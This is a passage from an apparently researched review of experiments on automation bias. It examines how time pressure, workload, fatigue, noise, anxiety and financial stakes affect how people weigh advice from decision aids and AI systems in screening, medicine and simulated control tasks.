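In an earlier face-matching experiment, reported in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found that people who trusted the system gained more from it but also seemed more likely to endorse its errors. On average, both those who trusted it and those who didn't were less accurate than the system alone, although 46.3% of participants matched or beat its accuracy.

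The human reviewer made the results less accurate, which complicates the usual reason for keeping a person in charge. Hua and colleagues therefore question how well people can oversee face recognition in setups like theirs. The reviewer might still be worth having if she caught the most harmful errors, but the experiment counted all errors equally, so it couldn't test that.

### Explaining the advice

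Showing hurried people the reasoning behind advice might help them work out whether it is sound. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a simulation in which people had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an aid's advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a follow-up, describes the task in more detail. The person compares two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. These factors are weighted differently from mission to mission, and conditions along the route can change them. The basic display shows only how the aid weighted the factors. The fuller one also shows which conditions the aid took into account and their predicted effects on each vehicle.

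In the time-pressure experiment, the fuller display helped people accept and reject advice more accurately. The shorter, 12-second limit made them less accurate and increased their sense of workload, and the fuller display did not reduce this harm. Tatasciore and Loft take this as a sign that time pressure can affect how people process the extra information. People need time to read an explanation and compare it with the map.

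Hurried people could have become less accurate by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, so the drop in accuracy does not show whether they relied on the aid too little or too much. There was also no unaided group for comparison.

An explanation may help people without making them better at checking the aid's advice. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the aid, both in the time-pressure experiment and in an earlier one. They improved mainly at accepting correct advice and less at rejecting wrong advice. For reviewers of an uncrewed mission, rejecting wrong advice might matter more.

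The follow-up also tested a shorter cue that a busy person could read in a moment, a label marking the aid's confidence in each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. People took longer to decide on the less confident recommendations and rejected more of them, but they rejected correct ones as well as wrong ones, and overall accuracy did not improve. All participants had the same time limits, so the experiment doesn't show how the labels would work under greater pressure.

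### Adviser or trigger

People can use an aid in two different ways and make the same number of errors. A person may treat its answer as one consideration among others, or she may respond to it directly, with little input from the task itself. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues built a mathematical model to distinguish the two in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*.

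In a task taken from air traffic control, people watched two aircraft on converging paths and had eight seconds to say whether the aircraft would pass too close. An aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" beside the aircraft and was right 90% of the time.

In the model, a person keeps two running tallies of evidence, one for each answer, and gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. The tallies start at slightly different levels and grow at steady rates that vary from trial to trial. Suppose the aid recommends "conflict". On average, the tallies then grow at these rates:

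*v*(conflict) = *s*₁ + *e*

*v*(non-conflict) = *s*₂ − *i*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the rates the aircraft alone would produce. The aid can raise the rate for the answer it recommends by *e* and lower the rate for the other answer by *i*. The time a tally takes to reach the threshold is the distance it has to cover divided by its rate.

If the boost is large enough, the "conflict" tally reaches the threshold even when the aircraft supply hardly any evidence of a conflict, so the aid triggers the response. A brake can't trigger a response, because slowing one tally doesn't raise the other. The person still needs some evidence from the aircraft before she answers, so the aid only influences her decision.

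Each of 24 people made 2,400 decisions, half with the aid and half without. When the aid was right, people were correct 94% of the time, compared with 89% on similar trials without it. When it was wrong, they were correct 73% of the time, again compared with 89%. The aid's errors therefore reduced accuracy much more than its correct answers improved it, but people were far from obeying it automatically.

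Since the aid was right nine times in ten, people's overall accuracy with it was about 92%, better than people alone (89%) and slightly better than the aid alone (90%). Most of the results for luggage and faces did not show this advantage over both. One reason for the difference may be that the person and the aid were about equally accurate, so each had something to contribute.

Money probably mattered too, because accepting a wrong recommendation cost nine times as much as rejecting a correct one. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned no bonus. People did not know the exact formula, but they knew that accepting wrong advice cost more. Without that penalty, they should have followed the aid more. Using the best criterion, a person who is right 89% of the time alone could have reached about 95% overall, with 98% on trials where the aid was right and 63% where it was wrong.

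The brake slows correct answers when the aid is wrong. People who answered correctly on those trials took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 seconds on similar trials without the aid. The delay is harmless when people have eight seconds to answer. With a limit of two and a half seconds, many of those correct answers might come too late, and a person forced to respond early would more often give the aid's wrong answer, even though she trusted the aid no more than before. This is a prediction, because Strickland and his colleagues kept the limit at eight seconds, but they warn that imperfect aids could slow people down when time is short.

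People may use a more accurate aid differently. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. People used the 75% aid mainly as an adviser. The 95% aid worked more like a trigger, because its advice added directly to the tally for the answer it recommended. This direct influence was stronger in people who trusted an aid more. Even so, people who correctly resisted wrong advice were slower than they would have been without an aid.

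The results suggest that the rare errors of the most reliable aids are the hardest to catch, because people have less reason to look for evidence themselves. They do not show that a deadline makes people act on an aid's advice automatically instead of weighing it. To test that, an experimenter would have to fit the model to the same people under short and long time limits.

### Why the experiments disagree

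The table covers the experiments that varied the time available. A dash marks a blank.

| Task | Time limits | Aid reliability | Order of advice | Effect of less time on reliance | Effect when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone targets (Rice and colleagues) | Shorter and longer | High and low | Before the decision | Increased | Less time lowered overall performance with the unreliable aid |
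| Luggage (Rieger and colleagues) | 5 and 10 s | 85% | Before the search | No sign of an increase | No separate analysis |
| Luggage, first experiment (Rieger and Manzey) | 4.5 and 9 s | High and low | Before the search | No sign of an increase; less time did harm with and without the aid | — |
| Luggage, second experiment (Rieger and Manzey) | 4.5 and 9 s | High and low | After the search | Possible increase; less time did no harm with the aid | — |
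| Medical images (Rieger and Manzey) | Shorter and longer | High | — | Possible increase; less time did no harm with the aid | — |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 2, 5 and 10 s of viewing | 92.3% | After the first answer | Changed answers rose from 14.8% to 17.7% | Accuracy fell at every limit, with no reliable difference between them |
| Uncrewed vehicles (Tatasciore and Loft) | 12 and 25 s | — | Before the decision | Unclear; people accepted and rejected advice less accurately | — |

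The findings disagree partly because the aids differed in how much they could improve on people's own judgment. The face recognition system was nearly 30 points more accurate than people who had looked for two seconds, so they gained a lot by deferring to it. The luggage aid, which was 85% accurate, was barely better than hurried screeners. If people have even a rough sense of this difference, a deadline should increase their reliance on the face recognition system but not on the luggage aid, and it did.

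That can't be the whole explanation, because the first of the two earlier luggage experiments included a highly reliable aid, and time pressure did as much harm with it as without it. The order of advice could explain this, since the same kind of aid protected people when its advice came second. But the drone operators apparently had their advice while they were still deciding, and they did depend on it more. So late advice isn't necessary for the effect, and the harsher limits that Rieger and colleagues mention may have made the difference there.

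The number of seconds is a poor guide to how harsh a time limit is. Five seconds may be ample for finding a large knife but far too short for comparing two vehicles on three weighted factors. As *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* explains, some experimenters give everyone the same limit, some base it on each person's untimed pace, and others tell people to be quick. A shared limit may put slow people under severe pressure and fast people under almost none, and averaging their results can hide a change among the slow people.

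The experiments also measure different things. Hua and colleagues counted changed answers, which is close to a direct measure of reliance. The other experiments often measure reliance only indirectly, by whether the aid reduced the effect of a deadline. The face-matching figures suggest that an aid can do this without people becoming more deferential, if they have more doubtful cases on which to consult it.

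There is least evidence on whether time pressure makes people follow wrong advice, partly because realistic aids make few errors. An aid that is right 92% of the time makes only two errors in 26 trials. Adding more errors would make the effect easier to measure but would also give people good reason to distrust the aid. The air traffic experiment avoided this problem by running for longer, so that each person saw 120 wrong recommendations from an aid that was still 90% reliable. Repeating that design with a two-second and an eight-second limit would be a much stronger test than any in the table.

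## Doctors and prescribing software

Unlike many participants in the screening experiments, doctors have years of training. Their mistakes can kill a patient, and interruptions are part of their job. Researchers have often given doctors wrong advice to see how they respond, but have less often varied how hurried or busy the doctors are.

In *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 papers from several fields, with a focus on health care. They write that most research finds people perform better overall with decision aids, but that people often fail to recognize the new errors the aids introduce. They list workload, task complexity and time constraints among the conditions that affect automation bias.

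One way to measure these errors is to count negative consultations, in which a doctor is right before she sees the advice and wrong afterwards. The count excludes mistakes she would have made anyway, but it can mislead when doctors are under pressure. Suppose hurrying cuts the number of right first judgments from 80 in 100 to 60, and wrong advice overturns a tenth of them in both cases. Negative consultations fall from 8 to 6, although doctors are just as likely to abandon a right judgment as before. The share of right first judgments that wrong advice overturns is therefore a more useful measure.

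Goddard and her colleagues later asked general practitioners which drugs they would prescribe in a set of clinical scenarios. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports that wrong advice led a significant number of the doctors to abandon correct answers. Without advice, the doctors were less accurate in difficult scenarios, but they were no more likely to follow wrong advice in those scenarios. Goddard also planned to test time pressure for her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), but the response rate was too low.

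### Too many tasks, or advice that is hard to check

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) compared 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found automation bias even when people did only one task at a time. These tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and it was hard to check whether the aid was right. Earlier results, such as those of Parasuraman and colleagues in the cockpit, had led many researchers to think that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once.

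Lyell and Coiera explain this by the total work of checking, which adds up across simultaneous tasks. A person who only has to watch a gauge can check it at a glance, but if she also has to steer and manage fuel, the combined work may be too much for her. A doctor deciding whether a drug is safe may face as much work from that one task, because she has to check the drug against the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results.

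This would explain both sets of findings, but the evidence comes from comparing experiments that also differed in their aids, participants and measures. Few of the studies tested whether errors were significantly more common with the aid than without it. Tasks that are hard to check are also often hard to do, so people may have followed the aid because their own answers were poor, which can be sensible.

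### Right and wrong prescribing alerts

Lyell and Magrabi's prescribing experiment tested the effects of extra work directly. On a simulated system, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees each prescribed for nine fictional patients. One medicine on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out and prescribe the rest.

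For three patients, the system gave a correct alert about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it missed the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert about a safe one. For the last three, the students knew there would be no alerts. The experimenters told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the system's drug reference.

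Simple scenarios had three medicines and three other facts, such as allergies or test results, while complex ones had eight medicines and nine other facts. In a third version, the experimenters interrupted a simple scenario with a dose calculation that required the student to find and remember three pieces of information.

| Students making the error (%) | No alerts | Right alerts | Wrong alerts |
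|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, simple | 45.8 | 7.5 | 79.2 |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, interrupted | 54.8 | 8.2 | 79.3 |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, complex | 48.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 |
| Withheld a safe medicine, simple | 3.3 | 4.2 | 69.2 |
| Withheld a safe medicine, interrupted | 6.0 | 1.0 | 59.5 |
| Withheld a safe medicine, complex | 12.5 | 10.0 | 64.2 |

Correct alerts prevented about 43 errors per 100 scenarios, and wrong alerts added about 86. If missing a dangerous medicine and withholding a safe one are equally bad, the system would have to be right in about two-thirds of scenarios to be worth having. This assumes students would treat a more accurate system the same way, but they would probably check it less.

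The extra work did not make students more likely to follow wrong alerts. In simple scenarios, wrong alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine by 33 percentage points and the share who withheld a safe one by 66. In complex scenarios, the increases were smaller, at 27 and 52 points, but Lyell and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two types of scenario when the alerts were wrong.

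The researchers chose the number of students to detect differences of 25 points or more between wrong alerts and no alerts, so they could have missed a moderate effect of complexity. They also wondered whether the complex scenarios were complex enough, because without alerts, the students missed about as many dangerous medicines in them as in the simple ones. However, according to a later analysis, the students did find the complex scenarios more demanding.

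The interruptions were a weaker test. Students were interrupted only while looking at drug information, so the analysis left out those who were never interrupted. In the scenarios without alerts, this removed 36 of the 120 students, probably including many who were least inclined to check. When students returned to the task, their partly completed orders were still on the screen, and nobody was hurrying them. A doctor called away to another patient may find it harder to resume an order.

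### What the students checked

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used system logs from the uninterrupted scenarios to find out which pages of the drug reference the students had opened. When students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 27% with incorrect alerts and 18% with correct ones. Every student worked both with and without alerts, in random order, so the alerts probably caused the drop in checking. Students who received a correct alert also had less reason to keep looking.

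Students checked less thoroughly in complex scenarios. They spent 34% of their time reading in simple scenarios and 20% in complex ones. The median time was 2 minutes 45 seconds for a simple scenario and 5 minutes 25 seconds for a complex one, so they read for very roughly a minute in each. But the simple scenarios had three medicines to check and the complex ones had eight. The students evidently cut their checks short even without a deadline.

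Students checked less in the complex scenarios but made no more automation bias errors, which is puzzling. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been demanding enough to produce automation bias. Students also appear to have cut the reading that mattered least. According to the logs, they were about as likely in complex scenarios as in simple ones to open the page on the dangerous or falsely flagged medicine. Each alert linked directly to the page on its medicine, so a false alert took little more work to check when the list was long. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the idea that people over-rely on advice that is hard to check. A better test would keep the number of medicines the same and make the evidence about each one harder to find.

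Students who didn't open the relevant page were more likely to follow a wrong alert. This doesn't prove that opening it would have prevented the error, because students who already suspect a problem are more likely to look it up. Even among those who opened the page on a falsely flagged medicine, 46% still withheld it. Among students who opened the right page for a dangerous medicine, 46% missed the danger when the alerts were wrong, and 35% missed it when there were no alerts. Since students also missed the danger without alerts, much of this failure must come from inexperience or careless reading rather than automation bias.

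In a separate analysis published in 2018, the same three researchers examined whether the students' cognitive load predicted their errors. Students who missed dangerous medicines had experienced less load than those who caught them. Load made no difference to whether students acted on false alerts. The first result is probably because the load a person experiences depends partly on how much effort she chooses to make. A student who reads carefully works harder and catches more dangerous medicines. Similarly, Skitka's students who found the flight easy followed more wrong instructions. This doesn't mean that giving a busy doctor more work would make her more careful.

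### Pathologists with less time

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested time pressure itself in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. In their online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice sometimes led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of this automation bias.

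Time pressure did not increase this rate. It did appear to make the resulting errors worse, because hurried pathologists gave more weight to the wrong advice. Research on advice often measures this weight as

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A *w* of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a *w* of 1 means she adopted it completely. Suppose the pathologist's first estimate is 40%, which is correct, and the AI's is 70%. If she has plenty of time and settles on 55%, *w* is 0.5 and she is 15 points out. If she is hurried and settles on 64%, *w* is 0.8 and she is 24 points out. Each case counts as one overturned judgment, even though the second error is larger. The difference matters most when it moves the estimate past a cut-off that decides the patient's treatment.

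The findings about frequency and severity are both tentative. With 28 people and a rate of only 7%, there were probably too few overturned judgments to rule out a modest increase in frequency. Rosbach and colleagues word the severity finding cautiously.

In a later paper, Rosbach and colleagues (2026) examined anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, and again found a stronger pull towards the system's output under time pressure. The paper adds less support than an independent experiment would, because it comes from the same team and specialty. Anchoring is also not specific to machines. For Mosier and Sethi's pilots, it made no difference whether the first information came from a machine. An experiment would have to give some hurried pathologists the same numbers from a colleague to show that they defer to AI in particular.

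Counting overturned judgments also misses cases in which the doctor was wrong from the start. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), another study of pathologists under time pressure, examines false confirmation, in which wrong AI output reinforces a person's own mistake. If hurried doctors make more initial mistakes, wrong output can reinforce more of them, even if the doctors defer to the AI no more than usual.

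### How far experience protects doctors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

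Experience helped a lot, but the experts still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. These drops overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the starting figures. Experience also seems to have helped the pathologists. In the 2026 paper, those with more experience and a stronger belief in their own ability relied less on the system. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because they were reassured when its output matched their own judgment.

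Language models give advice in fluent prose, which can sound more certain than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this could plausibly increase automation bias, but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

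Van Zyl also writes that reviews from 2025 confirm that automation bias is more common under time pressure. In the pathology experiment, hurried experts abandoned correct estimates for wrong advice no more often than unhurried experts, so it does not support this claim. It supports the narrower claim that time pressure may increase the weight people give to wrong advice when they follow it.

### What a ward adds

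Over-reliance also harms real patients. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which automated readings of electrocardiograms wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The paper does not break these figures down by workload, so it can't show whether busy clinicians accepted more of the errors.

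Noticing a conflict between two sources may not prevent an error, as a case in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* shows. A nurse went to a computerized dispensing cabinet for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and saw that the cabinet's screen did not match the patient's medication record. She believed the screen, and the patient received diltiazem, a heart drug, instead. Staff discovered the error the next morning, when the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat. More time would have helped only if the nurse had used it to check which source was right.

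Some warnings about busy clinicians go further than this evidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The point about several tasks fits the cockpit experiments, but the prescribing experiment found no such effect from longer lists or a single interruption. People may also be tired at the end of a shift, and fatigue may affect them differently from workload.

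Pressure on a ward could make staff rely less on an aid. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, links cognitive overload to "default thinking", but a clinician's default may not be to follow the software. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera note that clinicians frequently override prescribing alerts. A doctor who has learned to dismiss alerts may dismiss even more of them when she is busy, including correct ones. The students in the prescribing experiment had little time to form this habit, but they still overrode the correct alert in 8% of scenarios.

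Checking can also be harder on a ward, where there may be no reference page with the answer. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) studied an aid that advised whether to admit cancer patients who had COVID-19. The aid assessed only the severity of COVID-19, so in two of the ten fictional cases it recommended sending home a patient who needed admission because of the cancer or its treatment. To catch the error, a clinician had to know what the aid left out and how to read the patient's results. Wysocki and colleagues recorded how long the 23 participants took but did not vary the time available, so the experiment can't show whether hurried clinicians would have missed more of these errors.

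Researchers could use hospital records to help answer the question by comparing how often the same clinicians accepted wrong advice on busy and quiet shifts. They would have to establish which advice was wrong without relying on the aid. They would also have to account for the possibility that busy shifts bring sicker patients and harder decisions, and that clinicians make more of the same mistakes on those shifts even without an aid.

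## Sleep loss, noise and anxiety

A commander in a crisis may be exhausted and frightened as well as short of time. Experiments that only impose deadlines or extra tasks do not reproduce the exhaustion or fear. A few have come closer by keeping people awake all night, playing loud noise or showing them a frightening film before measuring how they used an aid or took advice.

### A night without sleep

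Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology trained 32 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system. When a part failed, an alarm went off and an aid named the fault. Half the students had to plan and make the repair themselves, while for the other half the aid would also do this once they approved. The students could check each diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. The researchers warned them that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it before ordering a repair.

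Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Over the two sessions the aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

The students checked the aid more when they were tired. At night they looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day, and they took 22.7 seconds to order a repair instead of 19.6. Slowness from tiredness would not explain the extra readings, though it might explain the extra time. Seven of the 16 students who were given the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who were given it at night.

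That difference is based on only one decision per student. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about a 4% chance of a gap at least this large if sleep loss made no difference. The figures for checking are more reliable because all 32 students were measured both tired and rested. They may also explain why the tired students did better. By day, the seven who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 62% of the relevant readings, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them.

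The researchers had thought the opposite result possible, since earlier work suggested that tired operators save effort by gathering less information. They concluded that the students knew they were impaired and made up for it by trying harder. The students did rate the night session as more effortful. In one of their two side tasks, they were slower at night to click on an icon that confirmed a communication link. In the other, they recorded carbon dioxide levels on time about as often as by day. When the researchers took the aid away at the end of the session, students who had used the more automated version had much more trouble going back to manual work at night than by day.

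Extra care of this kind takes time. The tired students spent about 16% longer on each fault, and a tight deadline could have prevented this. The researchers suspect that tired people may check more only when their overall workload is fairly low. Tiredness and time pressure together could therefore increase over-reliance, even though tiredness alone reduced it, but the experiment did not test the combination.

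Sleep loss does not make people cautious in general, either. The research review *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* describes a gambling task in which people had to give up quick rewards to do well in the long run. People who had been awake for 49 hours did worse than rested people. The Berlin researchers cite other work in which people took fewer risks after up to 36 hours without sleep, so the effect may depend on the length of time awake or the kind of risk.

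Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment which suggested that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. The aid's first mistake was unexpected, yet the tired students coped with it better. Perhaps they did not need to adapt, because they were already checking nearly every reading.

A study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, adds little to this. People with automatic target cues performed about as well after many hours awake as they had earlier. But the researchers didn't test very tired people without the cues, so the cues may not explain the steady performance. Participants also reported a threat in about 80% of cases that contained one and in 72–80% of cases that didn't, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

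The Berlin result is evidence against the warning that clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors at the end of a shift, at least when they are tired but have time to check. It provides little evidence about people who are frightened rather than tired.

### Working in noise

Noise seems to have made people hand over more of their work to automation. Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011), in *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, trained 60 people for four hours on a version of the same life-support simulation, then tested them for four hours in noise and in quiet. The operators could change how much of the work the automation did. One group did so whenever they liked, a second received prompts to consider a change, and a third had to make a choice.

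All three arrangements reduced the harm that noise did to performance, partly because the operators chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy. This resembles the drone experiments, in which hurried people relied more on a good aid and performed better as a result. But deciding how much work to hand over is different from accepting a particular diagnosis. An operator might give the automation more to do so that she has time to check it. The result is therefore evidence that people under strain use more automation, but it doesn't show whether they follow more of its mistakes.

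In a follow-up with 36 people, those who set the level of automation themselves managed the system more actively than those whose level changed automatically. So operators who can call on more automation when conditions are bad don't necessarily become passive.

Sauer's operators may have used more automation simply because the noise made the work harder, not because they were frightened.

### Anxious people and human advisers

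The best-known evidence that anxiety makes people rely on advice comes from eight experiments reported in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012). Brooks describes them in detail in her doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013).

In the first experiment, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs. Half then watched a film clip of a mountain-climbing accident, and the others watched a documentary about fish. Before guessing again, 90% of the anxious group asked to see another participant's guesses, compared with 72% of the calm group. Among those who saw the other participant's guesses, anxious students moved their own 55% of the way towards the advice, and calm students moved theirs 39%. The advice was within 5% of the true weight, so the anxious students were right to use it.

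In later experiments, researchers made people anxious by having them write about an anxious moment in their lives, and asked them to guess the value of coins in a jar. The table gives the weight people put on advice, on the same 0-to-1 scale used for the pathologists.

| Task and adviser | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' weights, another participant | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Coins in a jar, another participant | 0.36 | 0.61 |
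| Coins in a jar, adviser said to be accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Coins in a jar, adviser said to be accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Anger had the opposite effect. In another of the experiments, people angered by watching a man being treated unfairly took less advice than calm people. A crisis can make a commander angry as well as afraid, so even if these results carry over to war, they do not show whether the commander would take more advice or less.

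Gino and colleagues attribute the effect of anxiety to lost confidence. Anxious people generally trusted their own judgment less, and this difference accounted statistically for much of the extra advice-taking. Anxiety also slowed people on a test of mental processing, but this slowing did not account for the extra advice-taking. The confidence explanation fits the face-matching experiment, where people were more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were unsure of their own. In the third experiment, however, the printed averages show higher confidence in the anxious group (3.62 against 3.00), while the text reports lower confidence. This discrepancy needs correcting because the explanation requires the anxious group to be less confident. Someone may simply have swapped the two averages.

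### Whether anxiety hides bad advice

Gino and colleagues also claim that anxious people fail to tell good advice from bad, so the extra advice they take may do harm. In one experiment, people rated other participants' guesses about the jars on a seven-point scale. Calm people rated reasonable guesses 5.44 and unreasonable ones 3.86, while anxious people rated them 5.56 and 5.29.

The next experiment measured whether people acted on the advice. Calm people gave less weight to guesses that were far too high or far too low, while anxious people gave all guesses similar weight. But the interaction between anxiety and the quality of the advice was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.08). This experiment alone is therefore weak evidence that anxiety makes people follow bad advice in particular, rather than all advice.

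In the experiment behind the last two rows of the table, the interaction was reliable, but it is less clear that the anxious people were making a mistake. A guess counted as "accurate" if it was within 25 cents of the true value. The average guess in a pilot study was $2.30 too low, so few participants can have been accurate half the time, and an adviser who was would have been far better than they were. Given what the experimenters had told them, the anxious people were sensible to give that adviser a weight of 0.60, and the calm people, who gave a weight of 0.11, made too little use of good advice.

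The experiments suggest that anxiety increases people's reliance on advice, including bad advice. They do not show whether anxious people make worse decisions overall. Brooks's dissertation makes no prediction about accuracy, because accuracy depends on how good the advice and the person's own first judgment were.

### How much the anxiety results can bear

All the supposed advisers were human. If anxious people take advice because they have lost confidence in themselves, they might rely on a machine just as readily. But Gino and colleagues also suggest that anxiety makes people want the company of others, which a machine might not provide. An experiment could easily test the two explanations by giving anxious people identical advice and telling half of them that it comes from a computer.

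The anxiety was also mild and unrelated to the decision. Participants rated themselves much more anxious after the film or the writing task, but they were never in danger and had no reason to fear a wrong guess. A commander's fear would be about the decision itself. That fear might make her doubt her judgment or give her a strong reason to check the advice.

Another reason for caution is that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an internal investigation found that her research on why people lie and cheat relied on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Gino denies the accusations, which involve at least four of her studies. A judge ruled against her on all eight of her claims against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*).

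Findings about her research on dishonesty do not show that anything is wrong with the anxiety data. Many Co-Authors, an online project, asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from. It has a page for the anxiety paper, but the organizers have not vetted the answers. Eight experiments that agree would normally be strong support for a finding, but in this case a successful replication by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

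### Raising the stakes

Some experiments with AI advice put money at risk, so the participants' worry is at least about the decision itself. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people online whether hotel reviews were genuine. People usually do little better than chance at this, and the AI was wrong on half the reviews chosen for the experiment. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, and in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one.

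The threat of losing money made people worse at resisting bad advice from an AI. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept their own answer about 6% less often if the advice came without an explanation, and 8% less often if it came with one written by a chatbot. With the chatbot's explanation, they also accepted about 5% less of the right advice that would have corrected a mistake. They seem to have become worse at telling when to defer, rather than more deferential overall, which would have made them accept more right advice too. However, the effect on accepting right advice was not clear across the whole experiment. When the chatbot explained the advice, a 30-second limit had stronger effects than the threat of losing money, in the same directions.

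Higher stakes made less difference in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points when nothing was at stake. Higher stakes did not reliably change this drop, so they gave no clear protection against the AI's mistakes, but they did reduce the extra confidence people gained from the advice by a little under a quarter.

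### The missing experiments on acute stress

Psychologists can cause stronger stress with a mock job interview than with a film clip or a small fine. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* (Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch, 2015) describes this standard method. The prospect of being judged often raises volunteers' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, so experimenters do not have to rely on their own reports of how they feel.

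Very few experiments, and possibly none, seem to have used this method or the threat of an electric shock and then measured whether people follow an algorithm's advice. Haduong and Smith say the influence of stress on AI-assisted decisions is understudied. The recent work they discuss concerns time pressure and responsibility, and the responsibility study asked managers how they behaved rather than observing them.

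The time-pressure results cannot fill this gap, because the conditions closest to a commander's do not all affect reliance in the same way. Anxious people took more advice, as hurried people sometimes do, while sleep-deprived students followed a wrong diagnosis less often. Acute stress could follow either pattern, since fear might narrow an operator's attention to the aid or make her check everything twice.

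A useful experiment would put half its participants through the mock interview and the rest through a calm version. Half of each group would then work with an aid that was wrong often enough to measure, and half without one. Adding a short and a long deadline would show whether frightened people stop checking the aid because they are afraid or only because they run out of time. Even then, a mock interview is much less stressful than fearing an imminent attack, the kind of stress that writers blame for the decisions aboard USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

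## People answering timed questions with AI advice

In the face-matching experiment, the photographs had disappeared by the time the advice arrived, so nobody could check it. A puzzle that stays on the screen is a better test of whether hurried people skip checks they could have made. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used puzzles of this kind online. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens, each with its own symptoms and rules. One alien needed tranquilizers if it had a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and under a separate rule its brain fog implied low blood pressure.

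Two medicines could be correct for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so the AI alone would have scored 0.70 on average.

Some participants had no advice, some saw it alongside the puzzle, and some gave their own answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A fourth group had a random mix of the three. To create time pressure, the experimenters displayed a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, and gave those who had already answered another 20 seconds to reconsider. People could carry on after time ran out, when the clock turned red and went into negative numbers.

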